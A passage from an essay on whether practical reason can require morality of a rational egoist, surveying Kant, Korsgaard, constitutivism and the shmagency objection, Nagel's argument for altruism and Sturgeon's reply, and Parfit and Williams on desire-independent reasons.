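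Other critics have dismissed the fact of reason as "footstamping" or "moralistic bluster". Kleingeld describes two attempts to explain the phrase. Kant's word *Factum* could also mean a deed, and Marcus Willaschek takes the deed to be reason's activity of making us aware of obligation. Ian Proops takes *Factum* as a term from legal disputes, where a claimant had to trace a right back to its origin. On his reading, the origin in Kant's case is pure reason. Both readings make Kant sound less dogmatic, but neither gives someone who recognises no obligation a reason to recognise one.

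Scholars disagree about whether Kant changed his mind between the two books. Allison places the crucial turn between 1785 and 1788, according to *Kant's Conception of Freedom*, a review of one of his later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Saunders agrees that Kant abandoned his earlier argument, and follows Karl Ameriks in thinking that he did so because he had come to set stricter limits on what we can know about ourselves. Tenenbaum denies that there was a reversal, since Kant never acknowledged one and introduced no new view in those years that would explain it. In Tenenbaum's reading, Groundwork III never tried to prove the moral law from a freedom that we know about in some other way. It used the two standpoints to explain how beings who often break the law can still be under it. Saunders admits that the text supports both sides.

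It makes little difference to the knave whether Kant gave up trying to derive the moral law from a freedom that everyone must accept, or never tried. Tenenbaum concludes that Kant is "an unlikely ally" for anyone hoping to derive morality from a conception of rational agency that does not already include it. The argument from the fact of reason starts from a person's recognition that he is under an obligation. A knave who feels no obligation, or who attributes the feeling to his upbringing, can reject that premise. Kant doubted that there were such people. He wrote that even the most malicious villain wishes he were honest when shown an example of honesty. That may be true of most villains, but it is a claim about what they are like, and Kant could not point to a mistake in reasoning made by a villain who had no such wish.

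## From valuing anything to valuing humanity: Korsgaard and the standards built into agency

Kant's later argument gives no reason to a knave who recognises no obligation. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher at Harvard, starts instead from the ends that even a knave thinks worth pursuing. She argues that anyone who has such an end must value humanity, in himself and in everyone else.

Her conclusion is Kant's formula of humanity, which commands us to always treat every human being as an end, and never merely as a means. The formula permits a passenger to use a taxi driver as a means of getting somewhere, but a passenger who runs off without paying treats the driver merely as a means. Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to decide on one's ends through rational choice.

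In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) holds that freedom alone does not commit an agent to morality. She separates two principles that Kant treated as one. What she calls the categorical imperative requires only that a free will act on some principle it can regard as a law. The moral law requires it to act on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. An egoist can satisfy the categorical imperative with a law that covers only his own interests over his whole life, so Korsgaard needs another argument to show that he is committed to the moral law.

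### The regress argument

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates an argument she first published in 1986. Suppose a man spends his Saturdays hunting for a rare stamp. The argument runs:

1. He takes finding the stamp to be worth the trouble.
2. A stamp is only a scrap of coloured paper, and nothing makes finding it worthwhile except his choosing to look for it.
3. So he must value his own power to choose his ends.
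4. So he must value that power in everyone.

Philosophers call this the regress argument because it works back from the value of the stamp to whatever that value depends on. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant's text contains this regress, but the argument could still be good.

Step 1 requires little. Korsgaard thinks people, unlike other animals, can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. If the collector decides that wanting the stamp is reason enough, he has accepted step 1.

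Step 2 is plausible for stamps but less so for relief from a toothache, which seems worth having whatever anyone chooses. Korsgaard replies that pain hurts because we fight the sensation, and that this is why lying down helps even though the sensation stays the same. Anyone who still thinks pain is bad in itself will reject the argument at this step.

### Whether the source of value must be valuable

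Something can owe its value to a thing that has none. Medicine is valuable only because people fall ill, but that does not make illness valuable. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, quotes Korsgaard's claim that rational nature "must itself be something of unconditional value" to play its role as the condition of all other value. The medicine example suggests that rational nature could play this role without having unconditional value itself.

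Korsgaard now defends step 3 differently. She says that valuing a person is treating what matters to him as mattering. A man who values his wife takes her plans seriously because they are hers. The collector treats the stamp as worth finding simply because it interests him, so he already values himself in this sense.

This avoids the objection about medicine, but it makes the conclusion much weaker. Even a ruthless egoist values himself if that means only that he considers his own interests worth pursuing. It is also unclear whether the collector values himself as a rational chooser or as a creature with interests. Korsgaard has come to think that it is partly the second, so she now holds that animals are ends in themselves too. An egoist could say that he values himself as neither, and is simply looking after himself.

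*The Sources of Normativity* reaches step 3 by another route. A practical identity is a description under which a person values himself and finds his life worth living, such as father, Catholic or stamp collector. These identities give people reasons, and they create obligations by ruling out whatever a person could not do while still thinking of himself in that way. Most of them are optional. But someone who asks why he needs any such identity will find that he needs one because he is human, and humans cannot act without reasons. Korsgaard argues that he must therefore value being human if any of his other identities are to matter to him. This is doubtful too, because a person can have a need without valuing the part of his nature that produces it. For example, people need food, but they need not value being animals that get hungry.

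*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, published in *Dialogue* in 2025, revisits this part of her theory in light of work by Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton.

### From his own humanity to everyone's

Suppose the collector does have to value his own power of choice, and a rival who wants the same stamp has to value hers. Korsgaard accepts the rational egoist's reply that consistency does not turn one person's reasons into another's, and she uses it against both Nagel and Gewirth. She adds that even if consistency did require the collector to respect his rival, the obligation would be to himself and not to her.

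Korsgaard's later work compares humanity with citizenship. If a woman says that she may vote because she is a citizen, she has to admit that other citizens may vote too. She can prize and protect her own intelligence, by contrast, without caring about anyone else's. Korsgaard thinks that valuing one's humanity is like claiming a vote. When the collector chooses an end, he expects other people to respect his choice because he is a rational being. So he must grant his rival the same standing, and deceiving her would violate it.

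The comparison works for citizens because the law already requires others to count their votes. But the collector, like Gewirth's thief, can want other people to leave him alone without claiming that they have a duty to.

### Public reasons

Korsgaard's main answer to the egoist is that he misunderstands what reasons are. He thinks of them as private, so that each person's reasons belong only to that person. Korsgaard argues that reasons cannot be private, any more than the meanings of words can.

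Korsgaard relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that other people could not possibly understand. Suppose a man calls a certain sensation "S", and nothing identifies the sensation except that it makes him feel like saying "S". He can never use the word wrongly, because whatever seems right to him is right. But a word that nobody could use wrongly has no meaning. On her reading, meaning requires two parties, one who lays down how to use a word and another who might get it wrong.

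Korsgaard thinks that a reason takes two parties, one who lays down that a consideration calls for some action and one who might fail to act on it. When a person decides something alone, the two are his thinking self and his acting self. But other people can also give him reasons, because they can get into his thoughts just by talking to him. If a woman calls his name in the street, he can walk on, but he will be ignoring her and will probably feel that he owes her an excuse. When a student and a teacher agree to meet at three tomorrow, they seem to reason together towards a single decision, rather than each consulting a private list of reasons and announcing the result.

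Korsgaard's hardest case is a man tormenting a stranger, who asks him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The man realises he would resent it and would think the person doing it was obliged to stop. Korsgaard takes this argument from Nagel and agrees with him that it works only if the tormentor sees himself as one person among others. But she thinks he cannot avoid seeing himself this way, because to do so he would have to hear the stranger's words as mere noise, and nobody who knows the language can do that.

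Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that other people must be able to *understand* a reason, not that it must bind them. Korsgaard herself says that the argument allows a personal language, as long as others could learn it. The egoist's reasons pass this test, since anyone can understand why he wants the stamp. Similarly, a codebreaker who intercepts an enemy order to attack at dawn may understand it as well as the enemy's soldiers do and see that it gives them a reason to attack, but the order doesn't apply to him.

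A tormentor can also hear his victim's words as more than noise and still carry on. An interrogator who tortures a prisoner has to understand what the prisoner says, and a sadist may enjoy the pleas precisely because he understands them. Such people recognise that their victim is someone but do not accept that what he wants gives them a reason to stop.

Korsgaard's extension of the argument to animals makes this gap easier to see. She says that an animal's cries, like a person's words, are not mere noise and can obligate us in the same way. But if an animal can obligate us without language, the obligation cannot depend on meanings being public. It seems to depend on the animal's pain mattering, which the egoist denies.

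Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, describes a more modest way for people to come to share reasons. One person's interests become shared values when people take a certain attitude towards each other and come to share each other's ends, as friends do. This is a good account of friendship, but it makes shared reasons depend on people sharing ends, which they might not do with everyone. Korsgaard herself asks why these values should extend to all of humanity.

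### Cohen's Mafioso

If reasons come from practical identities, bad identities should provide them too. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, discusses an example from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour. The code requires complete loyalty to the mob and ruthlessness towards outsiders. He resists the temptation to show mercy much as an honest person resists the temptation to lie. He has considered his desires and endorsed the ones that fit his idea of himself, so on Korsgaard's account he seems to have an obligation to kill.

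Korsgaard thinks that endorsement creates obligations, so she accepts that the Mafioso's obligations are real, and not merely felt, for as long as he keeps the code. In her view, his mistake is that he stops reflecting too soon. If he asked why it matters to be strong and honour-bound, he would find that the answer depends on the value of his own humanity. That would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity, and so to leaving the mob.

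Velleman thinks this concedes a good deal. A Mafioso cannot become a different person while pointing a gun at someone. At that moment, his desires and principles may give him most reason to shoot, and his irrationality lies in being a person who has such reasons. Velleman compares him to a man who wants both great wealth and a simple life of reflection. The man may weigh his reasons well in every choice, but he is still irrational to keep both ambitions. On this reading of Korsgaard, a murderer may make no mistake in deciding to commit a particular murder.

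*Deep Reflection* defends Korsgaard against both critics, arguing that the Mafioso does wrong because he has not reflected enough and that Velleman confuses her theory of agency with his own. But this defence works only if further reflection would take the Mafioso from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone's. Otherwise, he could reflect for years, conclude that his humanity matters to him and his victims' humanity matters to them, and remain in the mob.

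Cohen also objected that a law people make for themselves hardly binds them if they can repeal it. Korsgaard replied that nobody can change her mind without a reason, because someone who changed it with every impulse would not have a mind of her own. Velleman points out that this requirement does little to stop people from repealing their laws if they can create new reasons just by adopting new principles. Korsgaard can prevent that by tying reasons to the desires and identities people already have, but this makes the Mafioso's code harder to repeal too. O’Shea's *A Law of One’s Own* makes the related criticism that Korsgaard cannot adequately justify the standards people use to assess their own identities.

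### Markovits's argument from coherence

Julia Markovits, in *Moral Reason* (2014), argues for the value of humanity from a starting point that subjectivists largely share. She accepts that a person's reasons depend on what she would value if she deliberated coherently. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, divides her argument into four steps:

1. Whatever a person values after deliberating coherently gives her reasons.
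2. She has to explain why her valuing something has this power.
3. It is not enough to say that what she values gives her reasons and what other people value gives them reasons.
4. The only coherent explanation is that she is valuable herself, and that what valuable beings rationally value is valuable. Other people are valuable in the same way, so what they rationally value gives her reasons too.

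Sobel, who defends subjectivism, rejects step 3. A subjectivist can say that each person's rational concerns give that person reasons, which is a single principle that applies to everyone and that strangers can understand. Markovits objects that a person who cared only about stamps, and dismissed what everyone else values, would be dogmatic. Sobel agrees that it would be dogmatic to think stamps matter for everyone and roses for no one. But a subjectivist collector can accept that a gardener's love of roses gives the gardener reasons, just as his own love of stamps does for him.

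To rule this out, Markovits needs the premise that something can give one person a reason only if its value gives everyone a reason. Sobel notes that she introduces the key claim here with the words "I suspect". He argues that a person can reject it without contradicting herself, though he does not try to show that it is false.

Sobel also points out that "incoherent" can mean either contradictory or unsystematic. Someone with a jumble of unrelated ends may be a little disorganised without contradicting herself. Even if reason requires people to organise their ends, the subjectivist's principle organises them too. Sobel therefore thinks that someone could be coherent and have no reason to be moral. The philosopher Sharon Street agrees, and has described several imaginary people of this kind.

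Markovits could reply that the subjectivist's principle itself needs explaining, whereas hers explains that our ends matter because we matter. But one can equally ask why we matter. Most people would be happy to accept that we do without further explanation, but a coherent egoist can stop at the earlier claim that our ends matter.

### Standards built into agency

Constitutivism is the view that norms bind agents because following them is part of what it is to act at all. Similarly, someone who keeps moving his bishops like knights is not playing chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists must show both that moral norms follow from the nature of agency and that nobody can opt out of agency as people can opt out of chess.

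In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that people make themselves into unified agents by acting. A person has many impulses, and a movement is *her* action only if it comes from her as a whole rather than from whichever impulse is strongest. To be whole, she needs principles she can keep to at other times and in other moods. Korsgaard argues that only moral principles can fully unify a person. But a Mafioso who has kept to his code for forty years seems more unified than many decent people who live less consistently.

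Velleman, in *How We Get Along*, gives agents the more modest aim of doing what would make sense coming from them. He compares people to improvising actors who play themselves. If a miser suddenly buys everyone in the bar a drink, he will puzzle himself as well as his friends unless he can find some explanation. Because people act together, they also have to make sense to each other, which favours ways of living that they can all understand.

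Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, describes Velleman's strategy as Kantian, since it aims to show that morality is objective without assuming moral facts for our judgements to match. But Velleman claims only that practical reasoning favours morality, not that it guarantees it. A Mafioso who shoots an informer, for example, does something that makes perfect sense coming from him, and the rest of the mob will understand it.

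The philosopher Michael Smith starts from the function of an agent, which is to form beliefs about the world and use them to get what she wants. An ideal agent would do both as well as possible. But desires can distort beliefs, as when a mother who wants to think well of her son ignores evidence that he steals. Smith argues that an ideal agent would therefore have a strong desire not to interfere with her own reasoning. Since she also depends on her future self, she would want to preserve her future abilities too. He then argues that she would have the same desires about all other agents, because it would be arbitrary to limit them to herself.

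*Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) examines two similar requirements: not to interfere when others exercise their rational capacities, and to help them have such capacities. These would rule out murder, since it destroys all of a person's capacities. But an ideal agent might not need Smith's special desire if she had no desires that distorted her beliefs. The extension to other people is also doubtful, because an agent's own mistakes spoil her plans, while a rival's mistakes may help them.

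### The shmagency objection

In 2006 David Enoch argued that constitutivism fails even if it describes agency correctly. In a passage Ferrero quotes, Enoch imagines someone replying to Korsgaard that perhaps nobody can act without aiming to constitute herself, but "why should I be an agent?" She is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but does not have that aim, and to perform "shmactions", which are just like actions but without the aim.

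Enoch argues that the rules of chess give no reason to someone who does not care whether he is playing chess. He would need a reason to play, which the rules cannot provide. Similarly, the standards of agency have authority only over someone who has a reason to be an agent. Any such reason must come from outside those standards, in which case constitutivists have not explained where all reasons come from. Without one, the shmagent can ignore the standards.

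Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls within it, since people are exercising agency both when they play chess and when they decide to stop. Second, anyone who asks whether to go on being an agent has to use her agency to answer. She can fall asleep, or even decide to end her life, but she makes that decision by weighing reasons and choosing means, as agents do. A shmagent can challenge a constitutivist only by asking for reasons and giving them, which already makes her an agent.

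In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) returned to the dispute, arguing that even if people cannot avoid doing something, it does not follow that they ought to do it. A man who cannot leave a game of chess, for example, may still have no reason to try to win. An ordinary agent, not only a shmagent, can raise the objection by asking whether the aims she is stuck with deserve her support. Pointing out that she is using those aims to ask does not answer her question.

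Enoch seems right that inescapability alone does not give the standards of agency authority. It explains why an agent keeps following them, but she wants to know whether they justify anything. Ferrero allows that agency might fail to justify itself when agents reflect on it.

Some constitutivists reply that they do not need to show that anyone has a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. A man who had no good reason to become a father still has a father's reasons once his child is born. But this example is convincing largely because the child matters, whatever the father's aims are. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated Enoch's objection, and that both sides have misunderstood where agency's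 standards get their authority.

Even if constitutivists can answer Enoch, they still have to derive morality from agency. Ferrero's reply is most convincing for aims that every agent plainly has, such as achieving her goals and keeping her plans from undermining each other. But the Mafioso has these aims too, and some critics think they are too minimal to support any substantive norms, a problem Ferrero leaves aside.

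Constitutivists could build more into agency, such as respect for every rational being, and morality would then follow easily. But the Mafioso could truthfully say that he has never been an agent in that sense. He still makes plans, discusses them with his associates, and changes them when someone gives him a good reason to. If he counts as a shmagent, then shmagents can argue, and Ferrero can no longer dismiss their challenge by saying that anyone who argues must already be an agent.

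## From prudence to altruism: Nagel's argument

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a rational person must care about her own future, whatever she wants now, and that she must care about other people for much the same reason. Even a Mafioso who plans a shooting for next week shows some concern for the future, and Nagel thought that such concern commits people to more than they realise.

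Nagel called an act altruistic if the belief that it will help someone else, or spare him harm, is enough to motivate it. Such an act need not be heroic. Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, quotes Nagel's examples of telling a man that he has a flat tyre, or a wasp on his hamburger. Nagel hoped to show that the principles behind such acts are as inescapable as the laws of logic.

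### Desires that come from reasons

Hume would say that a woman who warns a stranger about a wasp must already have wanted him not to be stung. Nagel's answer depends on distinguishing two sorts of desire. An unmotivated desire comes over a person, as hunger does. A person reaches a motivated desire by deliberating, as when she wants to go to the shop because she has noticed there will be nothing to eat tomorrow.

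Nagel grants that anyone who acts for an end wants that end, but he thinks this may be trivially true. If a woman speaks up because she thinks a stranger will otherwise be hurt, we can say that she wanted to spare him, but in Nagel's view this may only redescribe what she did. He holds that whatever explains her action also explains her desire, and that the explanation need not include a further desire.

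This passage takes up barely two pages, but Philippa Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy all endorsed it. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks they should not have. If someone acts for an end, it may follow that she desired it, but it does not follow that the desire played no part in producing her action. Similarly, being a son entails having parents, but parents still play a part in producing sons.

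Perhaps Nagel meant only that it is conceptually possible for a belief to move someone without an active desire. Pigden replies that this shows little, since flying pigs are conceptually possible too, and that even this modest claim requires Nagel to assume that a desire is not, by definition, a kind of cause. Pigden asked first-year students whether a desire for light had caused a woman to flip a switch, and about 72% at Oxford Brookes University and 89% at Otago said yes.

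Pigden is right about the inference, but a desire can be an active cause and still be the product of reasoning. Nagel could accept that the woman's desire to spare the stranger is the only cause of her action, and then ask where the desire came from. If she can acquire it just by recognising that his pain is a reason to help, then callous people could acquire it by reasoning too. Pigden sees nothing irrational in being callous, and Nagel has to use the rest of the book to prove him wrong, because the passage about desires does not.

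### Why a rational person learns Italian early

Suppose a woman will be in Italy in six weeks and will need to speak Italian there. Nagel thinks she has reason to start learning now, even if she does not currently care how the trip goes.

A dated reason counts only at a particular time, while a timeless reason counts whenever the person can act on it. Suppose a woman is going to Italy, where she will have reason to speak Italian. If that reason is dated, she has no reason to prepare before she arrives. If it is timeless, then, as Piper explains, it is already a reason to enrol in a beginners' class.

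Nagel's argument for timeless reasons concerns how a person thinks about time. Suppose a woman will have reason to speak Italian in June. When June comes, she will judge, "I have reason to speak Italian now", and take this to justify making an effort. She can make the same judgement today without the present tense: "There is reason for her to speak Italian in June." If she believes only in dated reasons, she can accept this today without thinking it justifies doing anything. In June she will think it justifies a great deal, although only the date will have changed. Nagel concludes that she does not really see the present as one time among others that are equally real, and that in her practical thinking she has cut herself off from her future self.

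The alternative is that only her present desires give her reasons. Nagel objects with the example of a man who wants today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but will no longer want it when tomorrow comes. If only present desires count, he has reason to buy one, which Nagel finds plainly irrational. A Humean cannot simply disregard present desires about the future, because he needs them to explain why people save money or visit the dentist. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that Humeanism, properly understood, can account for both kinds of case.

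Nagel's conclusion about prudence is more convincing than his argument for it. The traveller can accept that June is real, and that its reasons will apply to her when it comes, without giving them any weight now. To show that she is mistaken, Nagel needs the premise that reasons she will have later must count for her now, which is very nearly what he set out to prove. The conclusion is still hard to give up, because a person who ignored her later reasons would keep undoing her own work. For example, she might throw away a train ticket at breakfast even though she knew she would need it at lunch.

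### One person among others

Nagel then makes the same argument about people instead of times. Suppose Jones notices the wasp on his hamburger and judges, "I have reason to put this down." He makes this judgement from the personal standpoint, his own position in the world. From the impersonal standpoint, he describes the world, including himself, without indicating which person he is, so he judges only that Jones has reason to put the hamburger down. According to Piper, Nagel holds that the personal judgement consists of the impersonal one plus a "basic personal premise", here "I am Jones".

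A practical judgement also has what Nagel calls motivational content. When Jones judges that he has reason to put the hamburger down, he accepts a justification for doing so, or at least for wanting it done. He may still take a bite, out of greed or distraction, but if he does put it down, his acceptance of that justification is enough to explain why. The argument then runs:

1. Jones's judgement "I have reason to put this down" has motivational content.
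2. If he sees himself as one person among others equally real, he must be able to judge impersonally, about Jones, everything he judges about himself.
3. So the impersonal judgement "Jones has reason to put it down" must have the same motivational content.
4. If Jones's reason is purely agent-relative, the impersonal judgement lacks that content. It tells us that a certain man has reason to look after himself, and accepting that does not commit anyone to wanting him to escape a sting.
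5. So if Jones thinks that his reasons are purely agent-relative, he cannot regard himself as one person among others equally real.

Nagel calls this condition practical solipsism. Unlike an ordinary solipsist, who believes that his is the only mind, a practical solipsist knows that other people have minds but reasons about what to do in a way that he can apply to only one person. Nagel concluded that all genuine reasons must be agent-neutral, so the pain of a sting gives everyone, including the woman at the next table, a reason to want to prevent it.

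This goes well beyond universalizability, which the rational egoist already accepts. Nagel objects that the egoist accepts a justification for wanting something when he judges that he has reason to look after himself, but not when he makes the same judgement about a stranger.

But it is not clear that this difference amounts to solipsism of any kind. Someone who hears that it is raining in Leeds will take an umbrella only if she knows that she is in Leeds. "It is raining here" affects what she does in a way that "It is raining in Leeds" does not, but this is no reason to think she doubts that other cities have weather. Piper makes a similar point about people. A woman may think of herself as "me" and of everyone else as "someone", and still sympathize strongly with others and have a strong sense that they are real.

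### Sturgeon's objections

In 1974 the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon published a reply, *Altruism, Solipsism, and the Objectivity of Reasons*, that most people regard as decisive. Thomas (2026) explains the reply in detail in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, an essay in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal *Dianoia*.

On Sturgeon's reconstruction, Nagel holds that anyone who denies that all reasons are agent-neutral violates two conditions:

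- **(C)** A person's impersonal considerations must have the same motivational content for him as his self-regarding ones.
- **(C′)** His other-regarding considerations must also have the same motivational content for him as his self-regarding ones.

A self-regarding consideration is one a person could sincerely express by saying "I have reason to promote this" or "I have reason to want this promoted". An other-regarding consideration attributes such a reason to someone else, and an impersonal one leaves open whether the person who has the reason is himself. Sturgeon uses Nagel's word "dissociation" to mean only a violation of (C). What Sturgeon calls the Impersonality Thesis holds that whatever someone can say about himself in the first person can be said equally well about him in the third person, and in impersonal language from the impersonal standpoint. Nagel then has to show that dissociation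 commits a person to denying this thesis, and that denying it is solipsism.

Sturgeon attacks these inferences one after another. His most damaging objection is that Nagel needs two assumptions he never states:

- A consideration has motivational content for a person only if he recognises it as self-regarding, or sees that it helps to entail one that is.
- A person who takes the impersonal standpoint sets aside all knowledge of who he is.

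Sturgeon uses a baseball example to explain why Nagel needs the second assumption. A player may believe that the runner on first base has a purely agent-relative reason to try to steal second. If he also knows that *he* is that runner, his belief can move him to run. So an agent-relative reason, stated impersonally, loses its motivational content only if he ignores which player he is.

Together, however, the assumptions prove too much, because they imply that everyone violates (C), the altruist as well as the egoist. Someone who has set aside who he is cannot recognise any reason as his own, so no impersonal consideration could have motivational content for him, even if the reason were agent-neutral. By his own reasoning, Nagel would then have to deny the Impersonality Thesis too. But if he drops the second assumption, the egoist satisfies (C).

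Nagel's best reply is to give up the first assumption. He could say that a person can want a pain to stop without first working out who they are or whose pain it is. Agent-neutral judgements would then have motivational content from the impersonal standpoint, while agent-relative ones would not. This would restore the contrast Nagel wanted, but it would not explain why every reason must have motivational content from that standpoint.

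### What Nagel gave up

Nagel abandoned the argument. He added a postscript to the book in 1978, and in his 1979 Tanner Lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, he no longer held that all reasons are agent-neutral. He still thought only agent-neutral judgements have motivational content from a detached standpoint. But he now called both agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons objective, because people can understand both from outside. He also no longer treated the difference between them as a sign of solipsism.

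The lectures leave room for reasons that come from a person's own projects and ties, and perhaps for reasons not to mistreat people oneself, even when mistreating someone would prevent more mistreatment by others. Nagel allowed that some people's reasons make sense only to those who share their values. He did not think that people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping are irrational, though he hoped that their way of valuing things would remain alien to him. Nagel (1986) developed this more divided picture in *The View from Nowhere*, where he tried to give proper weight to the personal point of view. *Going Nowhere* (1990) observes that *Possibility* had made no place for it.

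Nagel also changed his mind about what an argument in ethics can achieve, and now said that logic alone settles nothing. The man in Hume's example who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger may be consistent, but Nagel called him "unreasonable nonetheless (to put it mildly)". Nagel was accusing him of lacking substantive rationality, which the sensible knave never claimed to have.

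Physical pain remained Nagel's main example of something that gives everyone a reason. He imagines a burn patient in hospital who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks how the groans from the next bed could give him a reason to want his neighbour to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain gives him that reason by being just as awful as the patient's own. If pain gave reasons only to the person who has it, Nagel argues, someone with a headache would have a reason to take an aspirin, but there would be no reason for him to have one.

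An egoist will not find this as strange as Nagel does. By "no reason for him to have one", the egoist means only that other people have no reason to want him to have it, which is what egoists believe. In *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, Carlson (1990) argues that even if everyone's pain is equally awful, it doesn't follow that pain is bad for everyone, unless awfulness is itself agent-neutral. Carlson also argues that Nagel gives no reason to think it is.

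Nagel's better argument concerns what pain is like for the person who has it. In *The View from Nowhere* he writes that his perception of how bad his pain is does not involve the thought that it is *his*. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several arguments of this type and thinks that only this appeal to introspection provides some grounds for rejecting egoism. But a simpler explanation may be that a person in pain leaves out "mine" because he feels nobody else's pain that he could confuse with his own. Similarly, a woman who feels cold does not usually think that it is cold *here*, because she feels no other place's temperature, and she still heats only her own house.

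### Whether "I am A" tells anyone anything

Thomas thinks that Nagel gave up too soon. He tries to reach the original conclusion without relying on motivational content or on what different kinds of language can express. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows every fact about every mind and controls what everyone does. The observer would have no reason to make person A favour A over person B, since their experiences are equally real. If the observer then jumps into A's mind, it seems to discover "I am A" and so to gain a reason to put A first. But it already knew that A has the feeling of being A, and B the feeling of being B. Thomas concludes that it has learned nothing and so has gained no reason.

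The conclusion that it has learned nothing is doubtful. A hospital patient who has lost her memory might read a complete record of everyone on the ward, including how each of them feels, and still not know which of them she is. If the patient in bed seven is allergic to penicillin, she learns something useful when she finds out that she is in bed seven. Thomas replies that people learn from such facts only which body they control, and so what they are able to do, not whose interests to favour. But in saying this, Thomas concedes that a person can know all the impersonal facts and still have something to find out before she can act sensibly. Thomas would have to show that what she finds out can affect her choice of means but never her ends, and the egoist denies that.

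The egoist does not even need "I am A" to add any information. The observer knows that a certain act by A would benefit A, so if egoism is true, it can infer directly that A has a reason to do it. The observer is not A, so it has no reason itself to favour A. Similarly, a referee has no reason to want either side to win, but it does not follow that the players have none.

Nagel's own lectures illustrate how little follows from Thomas's claim. He argued that the fact that he is Thomas Nagel is not irreducibly first-person. He suggested that each of us contains an "objective self" that can view the world from nowhere in particular, and that his happens to see it through Thomas Nagel's eyes. Yet in the next lecture he accepted agent-relative reasons.

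Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* (2005), defends the thesis that any argument of this kind must fail. It is hard to rule out every argument someone might invent, but Nagel's version and Thomas's share a weakness. Both start from the belief that other people are as real as oneself and end with a claim about which considerations are reasons for whom. The egoist already holds that belief. To reach the claim, the arguments need a further premise connecting one person's reality with another person's reasons, and the egoist can reject that premise while agreeing that everyone is real.

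### Other times and other people

Even if the charge of solipsism fails, the comparison between times and people may still have some force. But the woman who gives up her evenings to learn Italian will herself benefit when she needs it in June. If she gives them up to teach a stranger, nothing that happens to the stranger compensates her. An egoist can therefore accept timeless reasons and reject agent-neutral ones without contradicting himself.

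He does need to explain why it should matter so much that a pain is *his* if it does not matter that it is happening *now*. Henry Sidgwick, who came to think that reason supports both egoism and impartial benevolence, raised this difficulty in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick argued that if an egoist may ask why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, another person may ask why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater future one.

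Parfit (1984) turned the question into an attack on the view that rationality consists in pursuing one's own long-term interest. An egoist who holds this view treats all times alike but not all people. He therefore has to argue with both a moralist, who is impartial about times and people, and a spendthrift, who cares only about what he wants now. If he tells the moralist that reasons can depend on who a person is, the spendthrift can ask why they cannot also depend on what time it is. If he tells the spendthrift that a mere difference in time cannot matter, the moralist can say the same about a difference between people.

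The egoist's best answer is that a person gets something back when she makes a sacrifice for her own future, but not when she makes one for a stranger. But the spendthrift can reply that he does not care today about being repaid in twenty years, and the egoist cannot answer that he ought to care, because that is the point in dispute.

Nagel's comparison of altruism with prudence is awkward for anyone who thinks that reason requires only prudence. But it does not push him towards altruism, because he could treat the two alike by agreeing with Hume that reason requires neither. The sensible knave could accept this with little change to how he acts. He would still cheat, and he would still save for his old age because he happens to want a comfortable one.

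## Reasons that do not depend on desire: Parfit's objectivism

Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher, thought it incredible to deny, as Hume did, that reason requires prudence. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even people who do not care about it. If he is right, some reasons do not depend on what anyone wants, and other people's suffering might provide such reasons too.

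### Object-given and desire-based reasons

Parfit thought that nobody can usefully define a reason beyond saying that it counts in favour of something. Objectivists believe in what he called object-given reasons. On their view, facts about the things a person might want give her reasons to want them, and so reasons to try to get them. He called the subjectivist's reasons subject-given, or desire-based, and took them to depend only on a person's *present* desires, or those she would have now if she thought carefully about the facts.

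Objectivists and subjectivists often recommend the same thing. Both would say that a woman with a toothache has a reason to see a dentist, but they disagree about whether she has a reason to *want* the pain to stop. Objectivists say she does, because of what the pain is like. Subjectivists say that she simply wants it to stop, and that her reasons come from that desire.

As Sobel (2011) explains in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Parfit thought that the state of having a sensation one dislikes is bad, not the sensation itself. Disliking a sensation is not a response to any reason, so a woman who cannot stand the squeak of chalk is no more or less rational than one who doesn't mind it. But because she dislikes it, she has a reason to want not to hear it. She can dislike a squeak only while she is hearing it, but she can want now to avoid one next week. This difference matters to Parfit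 because it means that a person might not want to avoid a sensation that he will intensely dislike when it comes.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against desire-independent reasons in his essay *Internal and external reasons*. A person has an internal reason to do something only if doing it would serve some motive of his. Williams counted loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as motives, and he did not assume that motives are selfish.

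Williams did not think that every desire provides a reason. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong, because his desire to drink it rests on a false belief. Williams also thought that people can discover new reasons by deliberating, which involves more than working out means to ends. They can imagine a plan in detail and lose their enthusiasm for it, or decide which of two aims matters more to them. He left the limits of deliberation vague on purpose.

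An external reason would apply to a person even if he could not reach any motive for acting on it by deliberating from the motives he has. Williams took his example from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams's argument that Owen has no external reason to enlist runs roughly as follows:

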